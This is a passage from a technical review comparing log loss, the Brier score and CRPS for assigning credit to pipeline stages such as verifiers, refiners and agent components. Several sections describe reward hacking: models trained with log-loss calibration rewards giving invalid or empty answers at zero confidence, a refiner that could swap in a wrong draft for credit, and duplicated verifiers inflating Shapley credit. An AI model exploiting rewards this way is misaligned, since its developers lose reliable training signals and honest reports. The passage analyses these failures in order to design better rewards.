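The additivity results favour log loss, but the choice also depends on whether distances between answers matter, how often a stage assigns zero probability to the true answer, and whether the credits will be reported or used to train the stages. For a pass/fail target, the choice is only between log loss and the Brier score, because the CRPS of a forecast on the values 0 and 1 equals the single-gap Brier score.

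### When a stage gives the truth zero probability

The case for log loss is strongest when the answers have no natural order and the credits should not depend on how the team groups them. Log loss is also the easiest of the three to compute for a long text. However, assigning zero probability to the correct answer even once makes the average loss infinite.

Verifiers that reject answers outright regularly produce such zeros. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of a difference in language, format or notation.

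Suppose a team scores a verifier on 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. On 999 of them, the verifier raises the true answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.52, for a credit of 0.039 nats each. On the last, it rejects the true answer, so the average credit depends on the lowest probability the team's software allows.

| Lowest probability allowed | Credit on the one failure (nats) | Average credit over 1,000 questions (nats) |
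|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.2 | +0.033 |
| $10^{-6}$ | −13.1 | +0.026 |
| $10^{-12}$ | −26.9 | +0.012 |
| $10^{-20}$ | −45.4 | −0.006 |
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Under the single-gap Brier score, the failure lowers the average credit only from 0.0196 to 0.0188.

The floor matters even more when a verifier rejects true answers more often. If a verifier gave the true answer zero probability on 10.4% of questions, lowering the floor from 0.001 to $10^{-6}$ would reduce its average credit by 0.72 nats, which is more than the log loss of a 50% forecast.

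The best remedy is to convert the verdict into a probability using the verifier's measured error rates. For the MATH-500 checker, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.104, so a candidate with an incoming probability of 0.5 falls to 0.094 instead of zero. If that candidate is correct, the loss is 2.36 nats. The checker's measured false-positive rate is zero, and using that rate directly would raise every accepted answer to a probability of 1. Adding a small count to each cell of the confusion matrix before calculating the rates avoids this.

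### Clipping the loss or mixing the forecast

Clipping replaces probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with fixed limits before taking the logarithm. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) clipped probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the loss at about 6.9 nats. Credits computed from the clipped loss still add up to the total improvement, as they do under any loss.

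For a yes-or-no target, log loss clipped at both ends remains proper but is no longer strictly proper. If the lower limit is 0.001, every forecast below it has the same loss, so a stage that correctly lowers a probability from 0.0008 to 0.00001 gets no credit.

With many possible answers, clipping can make the loss improper. Suppose one answer has a true probability of 0.95 and a hundred others have 0.0005 each. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected clipped loss of 0.394 nats, while putting everything on the main answer gives 0.346. The loss when a rare answer occurs is 6.9 nats either way, so a stage can move their probability to the main answer and get 0.048 nats of credit for being overconfident.

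Mixing changes the forecast instead of the loss. With $K$ possible answers and a small weight $\varepsilon$, the stage's forecast becomes

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With four answers and a weight of 0.01, a forecast probability of zero becomes 0.0025, so the loss is at most 5.99 nats. A probability of one on the correct answer becomes 0.9925, which gives a loss of 0.0075 nats. This is still ordinary log loss, so it keeps all its properties for the mixed forecasts. If the pipeline has a coarse stage and a fine stage, the team should mix once over the finest set of answers and add up the results to get the category probabilities. Mixing separately at each level would give a different total.

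The stage must also report the mixed forecast. If the mixed forecast is used only to calculate the loss, the stage can lower its expected loss by exaggerating. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It trained a verifier to rate each of two candidate solutions from 0 to 10, with a reward equal to the log score of $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v$, where $v$ is the rating. The paper calls this conversion clamping, but it mixes the verifier's probability with a 50% forecast that has a weight of 0.2.

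The expected reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability. A verifier that is 70% sure should therefore give a rating of 7.5, and one that is 90% sure should give a 10. Stage credits should use $\hat p$ as the verifier's forecast, not the rating divided by 10.

The formula seems to work well as a training reward. The verifier helped reach 77% accuracy on AIME 2025 with solutions from the larger model Qwen3-32B, using 75% as many tokens as majority voting. Garg and colleagues chose a logarithmic reward because they found that squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. Squared error is strictly proper, so it shouldn't do this in expectation. The cause is more likely to be the training process than the loss.

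### The Brier score as a reward for honest confidence

The Brier score is bounded, which limits how much one bad forecast can affect a stage's total. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, each question can change the total by at most 1. This is useful when some labels are wrong, when stages reject items outright, or when the score is a training reward.

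Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to train language models to state how confident they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing costs nothing. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks for an answer and a confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

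$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports $q = p$, the expected reward is $p$ minus the Brier entropy $p(1-p)$, or $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

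Replacing the Brier term with log loss breaks this incentive. The expected reward becomes $p$ minus the Shannon entropy, which for $p = 0.6$ is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. A model could instead get a reward of 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Write $\lambda$ for the reward for correctness and $S(q,c)$ for the penalty. Better answers always pay at least as well if

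$$S(q,1) - S(q,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } q$$

and the incentive can fail otherwise. For the Brier score, the left side is $1-2q$, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which has no upper limit, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. A clipped log loss does have a limit. With clipping at 0.001 and 0.999, a correctness reward of 7 would satisfy the condition.

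One experiment compared the log and Brier versions on a small prediction task. The model saw up to five draws from five options and predicted the next, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the log version, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its Brier score was a perfect 0.00. When trained with the Brier version, its accuracy was 34.4%.

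The log version didn't collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares five ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on that task. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. In two rows, a separate classifier estimates whether the answer is correct. One of these classifiers was trained with log loss and the other with squared error.

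| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Brier score on the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 |
| Same, with squared-error classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.32 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
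| RLCR with log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.22 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little drop in accuracy, and replacing its Brier term with log loss made it slightly worse. The results for the two classifiers are less consistent. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead and tested on other subjects, the squared-error classifier had the better Brier score (0.28 against 0.34). These results give no clear reason to prefer either loss for training a separate verifier.

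A bounded loss isn't enough by itself. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness reward and kept only the Brier penalty, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Applying the penalty only to the text after the answer prevented this.

The incentive problem arises because the model chooses the answer, and so chooses the event its confidence refers to. A refiner scored on whether its own draft is correct has the same freedom. It could replace a draft that is 50% likely to be correct with an obviously wrong one, forecast a zero chance that it is correct, and gain 0.693 nats of credit under log loss or 0.25 under the single-gap Brier score. Neither loss rewards this if the target is the true answer to the question. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid unbounded log loss in a reward like RLCR's, but it doesn't apply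 when measuring credit on a fixed target.

### Refinement and single outcomes

In a refinement loop, badly calibrated confidence wastes computation or stops the loop too early. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to check its own work. In each turn, the model produces a solution, a verdict and a confidence. The loop stops when the verdict is "correct" and the confidence exceeds a threshold. On seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.3% with about three turns per problem, 7.5 percentage points above the best multi-turn alternative that also had no outside feedback. The model matched a majority vote over ten samples with about half the tokens.

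The reward includes a Brier term but isn't a proper loss as a whole. One term penalises confidence in a wrong answer that the model calls correct. If the reward consisted of only this term and the Brier term, equally weighted, a model that is 80% sure of an answer it calls correct would do best by reporting 70%. Another term rewards correct answers that are ready to stop, which pushes confidence up. Such adjustments can be sensible for controlling a loop, but a team that wants stage credits should score the confidences separately with an unmodified proper loss.

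A Brier reward can also make calibration worse. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to forecast the winner of American football games in progress. Rewarding the model for how closely its forecasts matched the actual outcome failed, which they attribute to the noise in a single outcome and the damage that training did to the model's written reasoning.

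A single outcome is a noisy measure of which forecast is better. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability of a win and the outcome. A forecast of 0.7 then has an expected score 0.01 lower, and so better, than a forecast of 0.6. In a single game, 0.7 does better by 0.07 if the team wins and worse by 0.13 if it loses. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.092, about nine times the average advantage. Log loss would not have helped, because its standard deviation is also about nine times its average advantage.

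Singh and colleagues replaced the outcome with the rate at which teams had won from similar positions in past games. If that rate is 0.7, the advantage of the better forecast is always exactly 0.01. They also excluded the reasoning from the training updates. With both changes, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave its forecast directly was as well calibrated as the betting market.

Training a model on single outcomes can improve its calibration. Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions about news events, using a Brier reward on the actual outcomes, which reduced its calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also reports good calibration from such rewards, but warns that a model trained with them can learn to rationalise whatever happened. Noise from single outcomes is less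 of a problem when measuring a stage's credit, because it averages out over many questions.

Bounded losses also make missing forecasts easier to score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives unreadable output either the maximum Brier loss of 1 or a loss of 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast. Log loss has no maximum, so Turtel and colleagues had to set a penalty themselves, and they used 8. A team measuring credit can avoid this choice by carrying the previous forecast forward, which gives zero credit to the stage with the missing forecast.

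### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some training methods need no verifier because they reward reasoning for making a known reference answer more probable. As with the step rewards described earlier, the designer has to choose between the probability and its logarithm. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared several versions of this reward on mathematics problems with short answers and on tasks with long ones, including proofs.

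On short answers, all the rewards led to similar success rates, but rewarding log probability gave a much better log loss. On long answers, rewarding the probability itself taught the model almost nothing, because the exact reference text is so improbable. Log probability was the only reward that worked in every setting.

But on long answers, it also made the model's reasoning very short, and the results were about the same as from ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning. A low log loss for the whole system would therefore not show that the reasoning stage contributed anything. Measuring its contribution requires comparing the log loss with and without the reasoning.

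Long answers also make log probability sensitive to wording, since one unexpected synonym can lower the probability of the whole text. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the average token probability as the reward. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, as do two tokens at 0.5 each, although the probability of the text is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The average is less sensitive to single tokens but no longer corresponds to a forecast. Gupta and Joshi report that it still distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones well, with an AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier on the same kind of data. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the full log probability to provide a more detailed signal than a pass/fail verdict.

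Calculating log loss this way requires averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose two equally likely lines of reasoning give the true answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The model's overall probability for that answer is 0.5, so its log loss is 0.693 nats. Averaging the two log losses instead gives 1.204 nats, which is too high. Kwiatkowski and colleagues average the probabilities over up to 32 samples, which still overestimates the loss slightly, but less so with more samples.

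### CRPS and near misses

CRPS suits the many numerical targets for which a near miss is better than a distant one. Suppose the true value is 3. A forecast gives probability 1/2 to 3 and 1/2 to 9, and a stage moves the probability on 9 to 4. The log-loss and Brier credits are zero, because neither loss depends on how far the forecast values are from the true one. The CRPS falls from 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the stage gets a credit of 1.25. If the number is a delivery time or a cost estimate, the CRPS credit is more useful.

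CRPS also suits stages that produce samples without probabilities. *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction* (2025) trains a weather model with the form

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

which is half the energy loss described earlier. For the forecast split between 3 and 9, this gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, as before.

Estimating the last term from a few samples can create false credit. The simplest estimate averages over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself, so it understates the spread. For the example forecast, the expected estimate of CRPS is 2.25 with two samples and 1.65 with ten. A stage that only increased the number of samples from two to ten would appear to improve CRPS by 0.60.

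The "fair" version of CRPS leaves out the self-pairs and has an expected value of 1.5 for any number of samples. But if one of two samples is exactly right, the score is zero however far off the other is. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced an "almost fair" version that removes most of the bias and avoids this problem. A team that always uses the same fairly large number of samples can mostly ignore these issues.

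CRPS has had the most practical success in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) developed AIFS-CRPS and put it into daily use, as its *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind adopted the same training approach. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*, a second version replaced the first in May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts four times a day.

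A smaller system shows how CRPS can divide credit among design choices. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) trained three networks with CRPS in 2.7 days on one graphics processor. On 2022 weather, their combined forecasts had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based system for 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. Leaving out the last training stage made the CRPS 2.8% worse, and using one network instead of three made it 0.8% worse.

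### The scale of the target

Changing the target's unit from metres to centimetres multiplies every CRPS credit by 100. Each stage's share of the total credit stays the same, but credits for temperature and air pressure can't be added together because their units differ. Cheon solves this by dividing each CRPS by the CRPS of a reference forecast before averaging over variables.

The credits add up only if every stage is measured against the same fixed reference. If the reference has a CRPS of 2.0 and two stages bring the pipeline's CRPS down to 1.5 and then 1.2, their credits are 25% and 15%, which add up to the total improvement of 40%. Measuring each stage against the previous one would give 25% and 20%, which add up to 45%.

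A nonlinear change of scale can reverse which stage gets more CRPS credit. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds, and a forecast gives probability 1/2 to 10 seconds and 1/2 to 100 seconds. One stage changes the 100 to 50, and the next changes the 50 to 12. Their credits are 12.5 and 9.5 in seconds, but 0.075 and 0.155 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Log-loss credit is the same on either scale, even for continuous forecasts, because the change of scale multiplies the densities at the true value before and after each stage by the same factor.

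CRPS is also unbounded for targets that have no upper limit. If most programs take seconds but one takes a day, that program can dominate the average CRPS. A logarithmic scale helps when proportional errors matter more than absolute ones, but a team should choose the scale before looking at the credits.

When categories have an order but no unit, such as low, medium and high urgency, the ranked probability score is a natural substitute for CRPS. It adds the squared gaps between predicted and observed cumulative probabilities at each level, which is equivalent to CRPS with equally spaced levels. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for routing court documents that adds this score to log loss for ordered levels, and the Brier score to log loss for unordered choices. Log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the bounded Brier term is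 meant to keep a few wrong labels from dominating.

A sum of strictly proper losses, such as log loss plus Brier score, is also strictly proper, and its credits telescope. But this sum lacks the locality and coarse-to-fine additivity of log loss alone, and it is still infinite when the true outcome gets zero probability. Such a sum makes more sense for training than for reporting credits.

### When the losses rank stages differently

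Log loss and Brier score can rank two stages differently, even if both stages are calibrated. Suppose the forecast for a yes-or-no question starts at 0.5. One stage always moves it to 0.85 or 0.15. Another settles 45% of questions with certainty and leaves the rest at 0.5. On average, the first stage improves Brier score more, while the second improves log loss more.

| Stage | Expected log-loss credit (nats) | Expected single-gap Brier credit |
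|---|---|---|
| Moves every forecast to 0.85 or 0.15 | 0.270 | 0.1225 |
| Settles 45% of questions completely | 0.312 | 0.1125 |

The stage that settles 45% of questions with certainty scores better under log loss, while the stage that gives moderate evidence on every question scores better under the Brier score. Which stage is more useful depends on how its output is used. If people check every unsettled question by hand, the stage that reaches certainty saves them a lot of work. If the system must act on every question immediately, the stage that gives moderate evidence is better, because it is right 85% of the time and the other only 72.5%.

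Such reversals can't occur when one stage's signal is a processed version of the other's and both stages use their signals well. By the data-processing inequality, the processed signal is then no better under any proper loss. The losses can rank the stages differently when neither signal contains the other, or when a stage is miscalibrated. CRPS can also differ from the other two because it depends on distance, which is why a correct rejection got negative CRPS credit in the four-candidate example. In individual cases, the Brier score can likewise penalise a correct rejection that log loss rewards.

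Turtel and colleagues found a small reversal between log loss and the Brier score. If we treat their training as a stage and the original model as its input, the log loss credit on 965 test questions was 0.045 nats for training with a log reward and 0.040 for training with a Brier reward. Under the single-gap Brier score, the credits were 0.0208 and 0.0213 respectively, so each model did slightly better on the loss it was trained with. The differences are small and changed with the random seed, so they are weak evidence about which reward is better. A team that finds a reversal this small should treat the stages as tied.

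| Target and use | Loss | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered answers, or a question split into coarse and fine parts | Log loss | Mix a small uniform probability into every stage's forecast |
| Long texts with known token probabilities | Log loss | Average probabilities over reasoning samples before taking the logarithm |
| Pass/fail verdicts with noisy labels or outright rejections | Brier score | State whether it uses one squared gap or the sum |
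| Confidence reward for a model that also chooses the answer | Brier score plus a correctness reward | Make correctness worth at least the largest possible gain from disowning an answer |
| Numbers for which near misses have value | CRPS | Fix the scale in advance and use the same number of samples throughout |
| Ordered levels without a unit | Ranked probability score | Check that equal spacing between levels is reasonable |

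## When credit depends on the order of the stages

Under any loss function, a stage's credit measures the improvement it adds at its position in the pipeline. The credits sum to the total improvement, but moving a stage can change its credit, sometimes to zero.

When half of all candidates are correct, a verifier that passes 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones provides 0.278 bits of information about whether a candidate is correct. If a second verifier always agrees with it, whichever runs first gets all 0.278 bits of credit and the other gets none. Reversing their order therefore changes each verifier's credit, even though neither verifier has changed.

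At the opposite extreme, the target is the exclusive-or of two fair, independent bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The earlier example of ordered and delivered connectors works this way. Either bit alone leaves the target's probability at 0.5, so the first stage to report its bit gets no credit. The second stage's bit then determines the target, so that stage gets a full bit of credit, regardless of which stage reports first. A team that removed the first stage because it got no credit would lose the whole improvement.

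### Measuring the interaction

Let $A$ and $B$ be the signals from two stages and $Y$ the target. The chain rule for mutual information divides their joint information in either order:

$$I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B \mid A) = I(Y;B) + I(Y;A \mid B)$$

The interaction is the gap between a signal's credit alone and its credit after the other signal:

$$I(Y;B) - I(Y;B \mid A) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B) - I(Y;A,B)$$

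The right side is symmetric in $A$ and $B$, so the gap is the same for both. It is 0.278 bits for the duplicate verifiers, whose information overlaps, and −1 bit for the exclusive-or, where the signals give more information together than separately. For other losses, the same definition works if we replace mutual information with the largest possible drop in expected loss.

Two signals can be related even when their interaction is zero. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) combines the two extreme cases in one example. The target is a pair of fair bits. Both stages receive the first target bit, and each also receives one of two bits whose exclusive-or is the second target bit. Under log loss, each stage gets one bit of credit in either order, because the overlap and the complementary part cancel.

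### A case that favours the Brier score

Suppose two independent checks on a draft each return plus or minus with equal probability. The draft starts with a 0.5 probability of success, and each plus adds 0.2 while each minus subtracts 0.2. Two pluses therefore give 0.9, one of each gives 0.5, and two minuses give 0.1.

| | Single-gap Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before either check | 0.25 | 1 |
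| After one check | 0.21 | 0.881 |
| After both checks | 0.17 | 0.734 |
| Credit of the check that runs first | 0.04 | 0.119 |
| Credit of the check that runs second | 0.04 | 0.147 |

Under the Brier score, each check earns 0.04 in either order, and together they earn 0.08. As shown earlier, a calibrated stage's expected Brier credit is its average squared change in the forecast, and each check here always changes the forecast by 0.2. Under log loss, the same change earns more near certainty. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.119 bits on average, while moving from 0.7 to 0.9 earns 0.168.

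Log loss is therefore more additive than the Brier score in some senses but not all. Its credits add up when a question is divided from coarse to fine, but this example divides the evidence. Under the Brier score, credit does not depend on order whenever independent signals each raise or lower the probability by a fixed amount. But evidence from verifiers usually multiplies the odds. For two verifiers with the 80% and 20% pass rates above and independent errors, the second gets less credit than the first under both losses.

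### Informational substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Chen and Waggoner apply these terms to signals. Whether two signals are substitutes or complements depends on the loss as well as the signals.

Log loss has a simple rule for two cases. Rearranging the chain rule gives

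$$I(Y;B) - I(Y;B \mid A) = I(A;B) - I(A;B \mid Y)$$

If the signals are independent of each other, the first term on the right is zero, the interaction cannot be positive, and they are complements. If they are independent once the target is known, as with verifiers whose errors are unrelated, the second term is zero and they are substitutes. Chen and Waggoner prove stronger versions that also cover partial reports of a signal. (Both terms include the borderline case of zero interaction.)

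Independent signals are also complements under the Brier score, but verifiers with unrelated errors need not be substitutes. In Chen and Waggoner's counterexample, the target has a prior probability of 0.9 and each signal is right 80% of the time. If we apply this example to two verifiers checking a generator that is usually right, the credits are as follows.

| Loss | First verifier's credit | Second verifier's credit | The verifiers are |
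|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.105 | 0.085 | Substitutes |
| Single-gap Brier score | 0.0152 | 0.0190 | Complements |
| Accuracy (percentage points) | 0 | 2.8 | Complements |

A rejection by one verifier lowers the probability that the draft is correct from 0.9 to 0.69, so the best guess is still "correct". A rejection by a second verifier lowers it to 0.36, and the best guess becomes "incorrect". If accuracy is the measure, whichever verifier runs second gets all the credit for this change.

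A loss based on a decision can also turn independent signals into substitutes. Suppose a program works if at least one of two methods works, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. Releasing a working program gains 0.25, releasing a broken one loses 0.75, and not releasing it gains nothing. Testing one method raises the expected gain from 0 to 0.125, and then testing the other adds only 0.0625. Under log loss, the first test reduces the expected loss by 0.311 bits and the second by 0.5 bits.

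No choice of loss removes order dependence in general. Chen and Waggoner show that the two bits in the exclusive-or example are complements under every proper loss. In Hanson's market, which pays traders their stage credit, every trader does best by revealing information early when the traders' signals are substitutes in a strong sense, and by waiting when they are complements. A team that rewards components by their credit and lets them choose when to report could create the same incentive to wait.

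Complements also make it harder to choose which stages to keep. A common method repeatedly adds whichever stage gives the largest gain. With substitutes, this achieves at least 63% of the best improvement possible with the same number of stages. But neither bit of the exclusive-or gives a gain on its own, so neither looks worth adding.

### Three ways to handle order

**Removing one stage at a time** from the full pipeline (ablation) takes one extra run per stage and suits a team deciding whether to switch a stage off. But the credits may not sum to the total. Each duplicate verifier gets zero credit, although removing both would lose everything. In the exclusive-or example, each stage gets one bit, so the credits sum to two bits when the total is one.

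**Averaging over all orders** gives the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. To calculate it, take one order, add the stages one by one and record how much each improves the result. Then repeat for every other order and average each stage's gains. Write $v(S)$ for the improvement from a set of stages $S$, and $n$ for the number of stages. The average for stage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

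The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the stages in $S$ come before stage $i$. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains that this credit rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The credits sum to the total, interchangeable stages get equal credit, a stage that never changes anything gets none, and credits add when games are combined. The last condition lets a team calculate credits for each question and then average them.

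The main drawback is having to run every subset of stages, which means 32 versions of a pipeline with five stages and 1,024 with ten. Sampling random orders takes less computation but gives only an estimate. Some versions make no sense, since a refiner has nothing to rewrite without a generator's output. Each version may also need its own recalibration, or a stage could get credit for correcting probabilities that were distorted because another stage was missing.

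**Reporting a range over orders** means giving each stage's lowest and highest credit instead of a single figure. This also generally requires testing every subset of stages. But if the stages are all substitutes or all complements, the extremes occur when a stage runs first and when it runs last, so five stages need only 12 versions, including the full pipeline and the baseline.

The table compares the methods on three verifiers with the same pass rates as before. B always copies A's verdict, and C's errors are independent of theirs. Credits are in bits.

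| Verifier | Range over orders | Credit by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.278 | 0 | 0.123 |
| B, a copy of A | 0 to 0.278 | 0 | 0.123 |
| C | 0.182 to 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.214 |
| Total | | 0.182 | 0.461 |

B is a copy of A and adds no information, but it changes the Shapley values. Without B, A and C would each get 0.230 bits. With B, A and B get 0.246 bits between them, and C drops to 0.214. A supplier paid by Shapley value could earn more by submitting the same verifier twice. The range of credit across different orders reveals the overlap, because A and B can each fall to zero while C cannot.

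*Compositional RL* interprets the Shapley value as a model's expected usefulness across all the groups it might join. This interpretation suits a component that a team will reuse in many combinations. A stage that always runs third joins only one of those groups, so its credit in that position, or the credit measured by removing it, is usually more relevant.

### Five agent components in every combination

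*More Is Not Always Better*, the agent experiment described in the first section, tested every combination of components, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. These are the values for Llama 3.1 8B. The HotpotQA score measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
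| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On GSM8K, planning has a Shapley value of −5.7 percentage points. But removing it from the full agent raised accuracy from 24% to 42%, so its credit by removal is −18 points. A team deciding whether to switch planning off in the full agent needs the removal figure.

Reflection's value on HotpotQA is almost zero because it averages harm in some combinations with benefit in others. In the main run, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, but adding it to tool use and structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the harm shrank to 0.040 and the benefit to 0.005. Much of the apparent order dependence in a single run can therefore be noise.

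A model that gave each component one fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation in the HotpotQA scores and predicted combinations left out of the fit better than a model with pairwise interactions. The paper concludes that components' effects are mostly additive and that practitioners can assess them independently. This conclusion is too strong because most of the variation comes from tool use, with an average score of 0.204 with it and 0.043 without it. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the smaller components' credits depend on which other components are present. The 32 averages are also too few to estimate ten pairwise interactions well.

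### Using credit to train components

Dividing credit more carefully doesn't always lead to better training. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, tested several methods on an agent that divides money among ten stocks using a planner, a set of tools and a memory. Uniform credit gives each module the same reward, based on the outcome. The alternative combined three measures:

- Structural credit uses the record of what each module did, such as how often the tools predicted the right direction.
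- Counterfactual credit is the change in the outcome when a default replaces the module.
- Shapley credit uses all eight subsets of the three modules.

With uniform credit, the agent had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its volatility) of 2.13 over five seeds. The ratio was 1.04 with the combined measure, which gave Shapley credit half the weight, and 1.49 when a language model assigned the credit. Xu and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods added noise to an already noisy reward.

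The evidence is weak. The test period had only 28 episodes, and the paper's figures conflict. In its appendix, the combined measure and the language-model version fell to −0.07 and −0.53 after bug fixes, although the main results supposedly include those fixes. Uniform credit did best in every version, but the experiment never tested the three measures separately, so it can't show whether Shapley credit was the problem. The default agent also learns only how to use its memory, so the comparison provides little evidence about training several modules at once.

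*Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (Chistiakov and Yanovich, 2026) reports more controlled tests, mostly in simulated markets. One tested a training schedule that used each module's attributed errors to decide which module to update. An ordinary schedule that calculated the same errors from the labels produced identical results in all 36 main comparisons, so the attribution added nothing that the ordinary schedule didn't already have.

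In another test, a better component made the final prediction worse. One network predicted the price change during a trade. A second predicted either the trade's net result or its shortfall, the amount lost relative to an ideal trade at a benchmark price. Given the price prediction, either can be calculated from the other. When both prices and trading conditions shifted, training the second network on the shortfall reduced the average shortfall error from 5.29 to 4.40 basis points (hundredths of a percent) but raised the average error in the implied net result from 6.20 to 6.43.

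Replacing one component's prediction with a perfect one can make the net-result prediction worse when errors in two components cancel. Suppose the price prediction is 4 points too high and the predicted net result is 1 point too high, so the implied shortfall is 3 points too high. A perfect shortfall prediction would leave the full 4-point price error in the net result. Chistiakov and Yanovich set a limit in advance on how much worse the net-result predictions could get. They could not show that the predictions stayed within that limit under any of four market conditions, and under three the predictions were clearly worse.

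They also trained a controller that decided how much to invest. The part that estimates future reward learned either from the total reward or separately from its four components (returns, drawdown, turnover and risk). In markets where risk shifted, separate training increased the largest fall in account value by 1.5 percentage points. A likely reason is that errors of +3 and −3 in two components cancel in the total, but squaring them separately gives a penalty of 18, so training also corrects errors that don't affect the total. These were small networks in artificial markets, so the results show that the problem can occur but don't establish how common it is.

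This is another reason to score every stage of a pipeline on the same final target. If a retrieval stage is scored on finding relevant documents and a generator on writing supported answers, both scores can improve while the final answers get worse.

### Combining results from separate tests

Teams often have test results for individual components but none for the whole pipeline. Guo's *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) and Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026) address different parts of this problem. Reynolds argues that chaining two well-supported conclusions does not necessarily produce a well-supported conclusion.

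One study might show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. Another might show that lawyers catch most errors in memos from a research tool. Together, these findings don't establish that a tool built on the first model will produce reliable memos after review. The tool must also find the text, and its errors may be harder to catch than those in the second study. Reynolds recommends checking whether the output of one study matches the starting point of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Even if all five match, shared data or related models can make the studies less independent than they look.

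The argument is sound, and Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate it. It is useful in practice because it makes the connections between studies explicit. For instance, a verifier's error rates need to be measured again when the generator changes. Stage credits avoid this problem when a team measures them on the same questions in the same pipeline, but the problem returns when credits from different pipelines are added together. Testing the whole pipeline directly can make the chain of inferences unnecessary.

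### Can one score diagnose a whole pipeline?

Guo claims to prove that no single continuous score can diagnose a pipeline with two or more stages, and that $k$ independent scores are both necessary and sufficient for $k$ stages. Guo represents the quality of each stage as a number between 0 and 1, and calls a score diagnostically complete if its value determines all $k$ numbers.

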